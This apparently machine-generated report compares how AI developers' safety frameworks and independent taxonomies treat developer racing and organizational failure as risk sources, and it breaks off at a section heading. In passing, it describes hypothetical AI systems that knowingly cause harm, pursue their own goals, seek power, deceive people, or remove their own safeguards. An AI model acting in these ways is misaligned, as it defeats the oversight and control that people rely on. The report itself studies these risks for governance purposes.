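# AI risk taxonomies that count developer racing and organizational failure as sources of risk

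## What does it mean to name a source of risk from AI?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts possible harms from artificial intelligence into categories. Companies use these taxonomies to decide what to test for before releasing a model, regulators use them to decide what to write rules about, and auditors use them to check that no risk has been overlooked. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 taxonomies and extracted 1,725 separate risks from them.

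Companies that build AI models write some AI risk taxonomies, which this report calls developer taxonomies. Academics, nonprofits and public bodies that don't build the models write others, which it calls independent taxonomies. Both kinds cover what people might do with a model and what a model might do unprompted. Some independent taxonomies also include what developers themselves do, such as racing and organizational failure. Racing means that developers or states sacrifice some safety to speed up AI work and beat rivals. Organizational failure means harm that results from a developer's own incentives, decisions, communication and controls.

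Whether developer racing and organizational failure belong on a list of AI risks depends partly on the evidence and partly on what kind of thing the list is meant to contain. People who seem to disagree about racing may only be disagreeing about the latter.

### Risk, hazard and risk source

Risk management is an older field than AI safety, and most of its vocabulary carries over. *Risk management* (2018), the general guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes good effects as well as bad ones, and people who work on safety usually want a narrower definition. The Society for Risk Analysis's glossary committee (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to agree on one set of definitions, and listed seven for risk alone. Slattery and colleagues used the first, "the possibility of an unfortunate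 occurrence", to define AI risk. The society's glossary defines harm as physical or psychological injury or damage.

A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. The Society for Risk Analysis specifies that it can be an action, a component, a system or an event. A company's decision can therefore be a risk source, as can a piece of software.

Definitions of "hazard" differ. The Society for Risk Analysis uses the word for any risk source whose possible consequences include harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reserve it for things that are harmful in themselves, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources, such as poor data and "ambiguous decision authority", are not inherently harmful but produce risk through the way people and information interact. A company in which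 nobody is sure who may stop a launch contains a risk source of this second kind. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, also count organizational factors as sources of risk, but they call safety culture and management "systemic hazards". Under all of these definitions, a developer's conduct counts as a source of risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a rough equation that helps with the last term, the risk amplifier:

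$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication sign only means that the three interact. A chemical plant can lower the risk from a leak by using milder chemicals (less hazard), building far from town (less exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). If the plant cuts its clothing budget, the risk rises even though the chemicals are the same.

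An amplifier is, roughly, a condition that makes other risks more likely or worse without starting a harm itself. Neither ISO nor the Society for Risk Analysis defines the term. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use it for race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, failures to cooperate and the unpredictability of AI progress, which they believe worsen every kind of AI risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing under "Factors that worsen these risks". Amplifiers are hard to distinguish from sources, because a source may also give rise to risk only in combination with something else, and writers on AI disagree about which of the two racing is.

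### Sorting by harm and sorting by cause

Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning tool six weeks early, skipping the last round of fraud tests, because a rival is about to release one. Criminals then use the tool to impersonate victims' relatives and empty the victims' bank accounts. A taxonomy organized by harm would classify this as fraud, but one organized by cause could name the criminals, the company that skipped the tests, or the market that rewarded releasing first, depending on how far back it traces the causes.

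The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, sorts risks by harm into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The voice-cloning case goes under misuse and crime, along with the real campaigns the FBI has recorded since April 2025 in which AI-generated voices impersonate senior US officials. None of the five areas clearly fits the early release, probably because they classify harms and an early release is not itself a harm.

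Slattery and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to merge their 74 taxonomies into one. Some covered antecedents (how, when or why a risk arises) and others covered outcomes. These could not be combined, so the team built two taxonomies. For the one about outcomes, they started from a 2022 list of harms from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and coded their collected risks against it until they found risks that didn't fit. Competition between developers was among the most common of these, along with other failures of governance, so they added a category for it. "Competitive dynamics" is now number 6.4, under socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside inequality and the energy use of data centers, which seems a little odd because it is a cause listed among effects.

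A taxonomy that sorts risks by cause can also leave out the developer. *Astra* (2026) has a causal taxonomy with an entry for who is responsible. This is the AI system if a failure is intrinsic to the design, and the end user if somebody causes harm on purpose. Under that rule, if a health chatbot spreads misinformation because its makers gave it poor data, the chatbot is responsible. *Astra* does recognize development as a stage at which risks begin, but it lists nobody at that stage who could be responsible.

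The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mixes the two principles. Its main headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, where "systemic" covers effects on the labor market and on human autonomy. These correspond roughly to the user, the machine and society. The report discusses institutional challenges in its chapter on managing risk rather than under any of these headings.

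(The vocabulary is a trap here. "Systemic" means jobs and autonomy in that report and safety culture in Hendrycks and Mazeika. "Structural", for the World Internet Conference, means slow damage to employment and education, which is not what the word means below.)

Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy can account for developers, but not in much detail. It classifies each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing. Of the risks they coded, existing lists attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The lists placed 62% after deployment and only 13% before deployment, when developers make most of their choices. The "human" category is also broad, covering both fraudsters and chief executives.

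### Yampolskiy's grid

That causal taxonomy grew out of a much older one, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which was, to his knowledge, the first systematic attempt to classify the ways an AI could become dangerous. His grid has two rows, for before and after deployment, and four columns of causes. The examples below come from the paper.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
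|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the code | The source code has a bug, or the goals don't match human values | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A "seed" AI improves itself and starts pursuing its own goals |
| After deployment | Hackers take over a safe system | The system misunderstands a command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly | A self-improving AI removes its own safeguards |

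Yampolskiy's grid has no cell for racing. Its "environment" category refers to cosmic rays and alien signals, not competitors. A developer can appear in the grid as someone who causes harm "on purpose" or "by mistake", and Yampolskiy thought the deliberate cases mattered most. The voice-cloning tool would go under "on purpose, after deployment" because of the criminals.

This follows from his question, which was how an AI system became hazardous. Every answer is something that happened to the system or inside it. The grid has no column for facts about the system's makers, such as why they were in such a hurry that they missed a bug.

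### Why accident and misuse leave something out

By 2019, much of the discussion had settled on two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, typically with malice, and accident meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave out a great deal.

They argue that both labels describe only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer. They point to the European railways before the First World War, which nobody misused and which ran as designed. On one well-known but contested reading, interlocking timetables still forced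 states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and so helped bring on a war that few of them wanted.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed a third perspective, structure, by which they meant the environment people act in and the incentives they face. With misuse or an accident, one can usually find a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose different behavior would have made the harm much less likely. A structural risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off.

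AI can change the structure, for instance by making a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, which would tempt even a defensive government to strike early in a crisis. The existing structure can also change how people build and use AI, and racing is mainly an example of this second effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Google DeepMind has since made "structural risks" one of its four risk areas.

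People who study industrial accidents already distrusted single-cause explanations. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that older methods of analysis look for a "root cause" that sets off a sequence of events, and that these methods work poorly for feedback loops and for pressures that act on everyone at once. They recommend asking instead how various factors contributed. Ziosi and colleagues report a similar warning that fishbone diagrams, which work backward from a bad event to its possible causes, are poorly suited to competitive dynamics because those dynamics aren't linear.

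I think the counterfactual test leaves a gap, though. It works fairly well for racing, since one company can slow down while its rivals carry on and the overall danger may hardly change. It works much less well for organizational failure, because if a company with poor controls fixes them, the risk from that company falls, and by the test the problem wasn't structural. Yet the problem wasn't quite one engineer's carelessness either. Grey and Segerie give the example of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. Ford knew this, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept building the car. "Accident" is a strange word for that decision, but nobody at Ford was trying to hurt people.

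### Telling racing from organizational failure

The voice-cloning company could race even if all its internal controls worked. It could have an independent safety team, a reliable incident log and a board that reads the team's reports. If a rival then announced a better tool, the board could still halve the time for fraud testing, knowing exactly what it was giving up and recording its reasons.

The tool can also ship because of organizational failure, with no rival involved. In this case, the testers take all the time they need and find that the tool will impersonate anyone, but they send their report to a manager who has already left the company. Nobody else opens it, and the tool ships on schedule.

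OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model, once went wrong without a rival being involved. Grey and Segerie describe how a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. Training therefore steered the model toward the worst possible text, and it became as offensive as it could while staying fluent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. No harm followed, and Grey and Segerie reasonably classify the episode as an accident. It was also, in a small way, a failure of controls, because no safeguard stopped the run or alerted the researchers.

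Competition alone isn't racing. Drug companies compete fiercely to get drugs to market quickly, but Grey and Segerie note that these companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse to approve a drug and courts can make a careless company pay.

Developer racing and organizational failure often occur together. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count both the market pressure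 and the career pressure as structure, but what counts as structure depends on whom one takes to be the agent. Their classification is right for the engineers, who could change neither pressure. The company had no control over the market, but it created the career pressure itself.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treats AI races and organizational risks as separate categories, though it notes that each can contribute to the other. An earlier paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika drew the boundary slightly differently. It listed an AI arms race among risks to society, but put "competitive pressures that undervalue safety" and a lack of safety culture among the risks of operating a system.

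## What do developers' own taxonomies list, and why do they stop there?

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed structure as a third perspective on AI risk. Six years later, Dafoe and twenty-nine others co-wrote Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists structural risks as one of its four risk areas but leaves them out of scope. Other developers' lists stop at about the same point. The companies' own documents give some of the reasons, but we can only guess at the others.

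### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity. They leave the exact threshold for severe harm to society, but they exclude incidents that already happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes. The 2018 death involving an Uber self-driving car would therefore fall outside their plan, regardless of what it revealed about the company.

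| Risk area | What happens | Key driver | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | "The user is an adversary" | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | "The AI is an adversary" | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will | "Real world is complex" | Out of scope |
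| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person or system would not have prevented it | "Incentives, culture, etc." | Out of scope |

Shah and colleagues warn that their list of risk areas "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. They grouped risks by the countermeasures each needs. Malicious users and malicious models are separate areas, even when the harm is the same, because a company stops a malicious user by blocking access to dangerous capabilities and deals with a malicious model by improving its training and monitoring it closely.

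The word "knowingly" covers any reason for the harm that the system could in principle detect in itself or its training. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, that counts as a mistake. A model that turns down too many loan applicants from minority groups because of something it learned is misaligned. A faulty reward function also counts as a source of misalignment. The GPT-2 run in which a coding error flipped the sign of the reward would therefore presumably fall under "The AI is an adversary", although the causes were one line of code and the lack of an alarm.

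Developers' incentives might fit under "Incentives, culture, etc.", but otherwise this scheme mentions developers only to define harms by their intentions. Misuse and misalignment go against what the developer wanted, and a mistake has consequences the developer didn't intend. The scheme therefore has no obvious place for a developer that understands a danger and ships the product anyway, as Ford did with the Pinto. This might count as structural, but the definition excludes harms that a change in "one person's behaviour" would have prevented, and it is unclear whether a whole company counts as one person. The same problem arose in the Uber case.

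Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out because they expect ordinary safety engineering practices, such as testing, to handle them. They argue that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. The argument holds "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems", and people who worry about racing and organizational failure doubt that developers will. Shah and colleagues allow for an exception in military settings, where competitive pressure could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks, but they don't extend it to companies in that discussion.

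Shah and colleagues also bring up the Challenger disaster, a well-known organizational failure in which NASA's managers didn't take engineers' concerns about the space shuttle seriously enough. They use it as an analogy for AI systems that divide up a task, where the system at the top may lack information about how the ones below it reached their answers.

They leave out structural risks for different reasons. These risks form "a much bigger category", each often needs its own approach, and many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. They add that better alignment techniques will help indirectly. For example, a government can hardly require models to follow a loosely worded rule unless developers know how to train them to do so.

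Racing fits awkwardly into the category of structural risks. In their longer discussion of these risks, Shah and colleagues describe causes that build up slowly enough to leave "plenty of time to counteract" them, whereas critics of racing usually complain that it uses up that time. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, dictatorships that last because surveillance is so good, and deniable attacks that upset the balance between attack and defense. None of the examples involves competition between developers or how a developer is run.

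Elsewhere, the paper's summary calls for common standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety". In the introduction, Shah and colleagues concede that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". They classify this as a matter of governance, which they consider "equally if not more important" than technical work, but they leave it out of their plan because it needs wider society to take part.

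They are also less gloomy about competition than many writers on AI risk. As a warning against premature rules, they cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. (The comparison is weaker than it looks. American deregulation freed fares and routes but left the safety rules in place.)

Shah and colleagues treat the speed of AI progress mostly as a fact about the world. Among their background assumptions are that powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030 and that automated research could leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems. They conclude that safety methods must be ready at short notice. Google DeepMind is one of the few companies whose decisions affect those dates, but these forecasts don't separate the company's own choices from outside events.

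### What the safety frameworks track

Shah and colleagues wrote a research agenda, but Google DeepMind relies on its Frontier Safety Framework for decisions about actual models. The framework is a published policy on which model capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

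Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm for each kind of risk. They define a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum capability a model would need for that harm to occur. The company tests new models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model gets close, the company draws up a response plan, which usually includes better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safeguards such as monitoring. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached a level, its developers must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

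Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also start from what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that its April 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Company | Risks with their own thresholds | How rivals' conduct matters | Internal governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership |
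| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the industry, and may argue from marginal risk | A responsible officer, anonymous reporting, and reviews by the board, a trust and outsiders |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Google DeepMind may count rivals' weaker safeguards when it judges how much risk its own release adds | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation |

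The companies disagree about some of the risks to list. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the research "nascent" and the threshold exploratory. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

The entries on automated research come closest to covering racing. Google DeepMind tracks a model's ability to do machine-learning research because this could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It calls the ability a "cross-cutting risk factor", in effect treating it as an amplifier of other risks. Anthropic similarly reasons that if AI speeds up AI research, all the other threats on its list could develop very quickly.

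AI progress can cross Anthropic's threshold by doubling in pace, but the doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it, as opposed to "increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". Companies that are racing hire more people and buy more compute (computing power). The threshold therefore leaves out a speedup caused by competition, although the other threats would arrive just as fast. Anthropic wants to catch the moment when AI starts improving itself in a loop, and hiring more engineers doesn't create the same kind of loop.

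### When a rival is less careful

All three companies' rules take competitors into account, often as a reason to loosen their own requirements. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than that developer.

Google DeepMind compares its models with other developers' models as part of its ordinary assessment of misuse. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept the same level of security for its weights that others apply to similar models. For misalignment and automated research, its list of factors to weigh before a release doesn't include other companies' safeguards, probably because a rival's careless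 release doesn't make Google DeepMind's own model easier to control.

There is real logic in this. Shah and colleagues point out that if only one developer adds safeguards, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. Suppose that $r_i$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe if criminals could use only company $i$'s model. If they can choose freely among all the models, they will pick the one with the highest $r$, so the total risk is the maximum. The marginal risk of company $i$'s model is the amount by which the total would fall without it:

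$$\text{Marginal risk}_i = \max_j r_j - \max_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose three companies release models with risks of 2%, 2% and 0.5%. The total risk is 2%, because criminals use a model with the weakest safeguards. Removing any one model would leave the total at 2%, so each model's marginal risk is zero, and each company could truthfully defend its release on those grounds. But if the two careless companies matched the third's safeguards, the total would fall to 0.5%. The numbers are invented and the example is crude, since real criminals don't always know which safeguards are weakest. Still, it shows how a rule that makes sense for each company can keep all of them at a level of risk that none would have chosen.

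In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor, quoting TIME, reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

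The current policy, version 3.4, presents this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it will do regardless of other developers, and a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

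Anthropic attaches conditions to the argument from marginal risk. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary shareholder control, must both approve if the argument plays a major role in the decision. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if that risk looks small beside the risk from other companies' models.

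An appendix describes three situations in which the state of the competition would make Anthropic stricter:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it can.
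- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's three cases leave out what people usually mean by a race, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Its firmest promises apply when it has a clear lead or when its rivals are already being careful, which is when those promises are easiest to keep. For cases outside the three, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", and it did delay training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026.

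### Rules for the company itself

The frameworks deal with the developer's own organization mainly through safeguards. Of the three frameworks, Anthropic's has the most detailed safeguards. An officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees receive its full risk reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The chief executive and the responsible officer make the final decision on most releases.

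When OpenAI revised its framework, it said that its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and recommends to leadership whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the update overall but calls this section "thin", because the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

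Companies that make rules like these must think organizations can fail. An anonymous reporting line, for example, is meant for employees who might not otherwise speak up. These companies have adopted some remedies for organizational failure, but they don't list it separately among the risks they track or set a threshold for it.

Developers' taxonomies do list insiders as a threat, but mainly malicious ones. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, controls should stop any employee from getting around the rules, "up to and including the company's CEO". Google DeepMind believes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. But a well-meaning executive who has promised investors a launch in March poses a different problem from an insider who wants to build a weapon, and background checks won't address it.

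Anthropic comes closest to naming organizational risk when it explains why it publishes a roadmap of safety goals. One reason is that safety work is otherwise hard to prioritize and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

### What developers say about racing elsewhere

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much blunter about racing in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of economic disruption. He treats racing separately, as something that worsens them, writing that commercial pressure can set off "a race to the bottom" and so make all of them "more acute".

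Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the danger from AI depends largely on "the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on how societies govern it. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trained it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A taxonomy of causes based on this essay would have to put developers' decisions near the top. Amodei also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

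In January 2026 he had already called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", and admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say so, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The remark followed a passage on authoritarian governments, and he went on to mention companies' control of large data centers. He seems concerned there with the power AI companies hold, rather than with haste or poor internal controls.

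Amodei has also discussed races between states. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that he was "still concerned about the idea of a race" and saw no contradiction between this concern and his support for export controls on chips. According to Semafor, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

Developers discuss racing openly in essays, interviews, introductions and explanations of policy, but they leave it off the lists that determine which tests a company runs and which safeguards it must add. Amodei's September essay is a partial exception, since it came with a promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. But a threshold in a framework obliges a company to act when a danger gets worse, and an essay can describe the danger without creating that obligation.

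### Why the lists leave racing out

The companies partly explain why their lists stop there, because they describe them as guides to work on models. OpenAI uses its framework to track "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". Google DeepMind limits its framework to severe risks from models' high-impact capabilities, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on its "most central measures" against catastrophe. On this view, racing is missing because no test of a model would reveal that its developer was rushing.

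This explanation is based on documents and works fairly well for racing, but the frameworks cover more than models. Anthropic's includes rules on what former employees may say and requires the company to analyze competitors. The companies also list automated research largely because it worsens other risks, so they can't leave racing out on the grounds that it only does the same.

The documents also give some support to tractability as an explanation. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks partly because a developer can do little about them, and Anthropic argues similarly when it declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. But those recommendations show that a company can write down a problem it cannot solve. Amodei also believes that one company can influence the race. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted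 them, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. The evidence is only his own recollection, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. If he is even partly right, though, a developer can do something about racing.

The difficulty of fixing organizational failure does not explain why developers' taxonomies omit it. A company whose test reports go to a manager who has left can fix the problem within a week, whatever its rivals are doing.

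The explanation that developers leave out racing because it is hard to measure rests partly on documents and partly on inference. Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, a capability belongs in the framework only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Racing would probably fail the measurability test, but it isn't a capability, so applying these criteria to it is a guess. Other companies have kept entries that they find hard to measure. Google DeepMind kept manipulation even though the research is immature. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the threshold twice between April and July 2026 without removing it. Some signs of racing would be easier to measure than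 either of these. For instance, a company could publish how many days its testers had with each model and whether that number was shrinking.

Legal exposure is one possible reason developers leave their own racing out of their taxonomies, though this is an inference. If a company listed its own haste as a hazard, a future plaintiff could quote it in court. The companies are certainly careful about which of their words have legal force. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as those in California's AI safety law, in separate documents. OpenAI published a separate framework in 2026 to show how its practices fit California and EU law. But none of this concerns racing, and a lawyer worried about admissions would surely have objected to Amodei's essays first. Calling for a slowdown also carries legal risks. The Associated Press reported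 that chatbot subscribers sued four developers in September 2026 over their leaders' public support for one.

The law may be more a result of the companies' frameworks than a cause of what they leave out. GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. A risk that the companies left out for practical reasons could therefore be missing from the law too, even though those reasons don't apply to governments, which can restrain every company at once.

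That leaves conflict of interest, which is also an inference. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while it advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is asking who should regulate the industry, and his argument needs another step before it applies to taxonomies. The step is plausible enough. A threshold for racing might oblige a company to hold back a profitable model that had passed every test, while a paragraph in an essay costs almost nothing. (Amodei would reply that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead "at many points" to stay true to its mission.)

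Companies may discuss racing in essays but omit it from their thresholds because of a conflict of interest, or because they honestly decided to limit the frameworks to models. Organizational failure is a better test of their motives, because a company could add it to its list without waiting for rivals, and Anthropic already has many of the controls that such an entry would require. Companies may have left it out because they prefer not to list themselves as a hazard, or because the people who write the frameworks mostly study models and listed the dangers they knew how to look for.

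## What do the "AI race" and "organizational risks" categories contain?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is probably the best-known taxonomy to give racing and organizational failure a category each. It is one of the 74 taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues collected. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who created MMLU, a widely used test of language models, wrote it with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he directs. The paper is written for a wide audience, with invented stories and many historical disasters, and much of its argument rests on those disasters.

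### Four categories and their causes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside divide catastrophic risk into four sources and assign a kind of cause to each.

| Category | Kind of cause | What they fear | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI to build bioweapons, spread propaganda, entrench their own power or release destructive agents | Tighter control of biological models, restricted access, research on detecting misuse, legal liability for developers |
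| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI or to hand decisions over to it | Safety regulation, records of training data, human oversight of major decisions, AI for cyberdefense, international agreements, perhaps public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A developer has a serious accident, leaks a model or suppresses warnings | Outside testers, evidence of safety before training, staged releases, reviews before publication, incident plans, a chief risk officer, internal audits, safe design principles, better security, more safety researchers |
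| Rogue AIs | Internal | AI systems pursue goals of their own, seek power and deceive people | No high-risk uses until developers can show control, an international off switch, liability for cloud providers, technical research |

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" credits its four kinds of cause to Yampolskiy, and they match the four columns of his taxonomy. But the paper replaces the cosmic rays in his "environment" column with competition between companies and between militaries, which his taxonomy had no place for.

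A single company could quickly adopt nearly all the remedies for organizational risks. Most of the remedies for the AI race need one or more governments to act, and the most ambitious, a joint international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would need many.

Some of the organizational remedies also go further than developers' own rules. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before some public releases, but Hendrycks and his colleagues want a positive argument for safety before training begins. They would also have a chief risk officer review decisions about training or wider release, rather than leave those decisions to "the whims of a company's CEO". They suggest that at least 30% of a company's research scientists should work on safety.

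### The military race

The military argument starts with weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone in Libya probably hunted retreating fighters with no operator in control. Such weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which removes one of leaders' main reasons for avoiding war. AI could also make cyberattacks cheaper and harder to trace, and a state that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

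If one army's AI can read a battlefield faster than any officer, its opponent has to automate as well. The fighting then speeds up further, until people on both sides can no longer follow it or catch errors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and kept it from his superiors. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Prices soon recovered, but a "flash war" between automated defenses might kill a great many people before anyone could stop it.

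Why would leaders who understood all this carry on? Suppose that building some weapon brings a 10% chance of human extinction, while refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If $E$ is how bad a leader thinks extinction would be, and $L$ how bad defeat would be, the leader will build the weapon when

$$0.10 \times E < 0.99 \times L$$

So the leader builds the weapon unless extinction seems about ten times as bad as defeat, assuming the weapon would otherwise guarantee victory. A leader who expects defeat to end the nation may not think extinction is that much worse. The rival's leader can reason the same way. If both build, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of disaster for everyone rises to 19% if the two risks are independent.

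Hendrycks and his colleagues invented the probabilities, and their conclusion depends mostly on the 99% chance of defeat. If refraining meant a 30% chance of defeat, a leader would build only if extinction seemed less than three times as bad as losing. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that states do accept such odds, since President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. The crisis is good evidence that leaders will run enormous risks, but weaker evidence that they can't stop, because Washington and Moscow later negotiated limits on their arsenals. Agreements of that sort are among the remedies in the race row.

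### The corporate race

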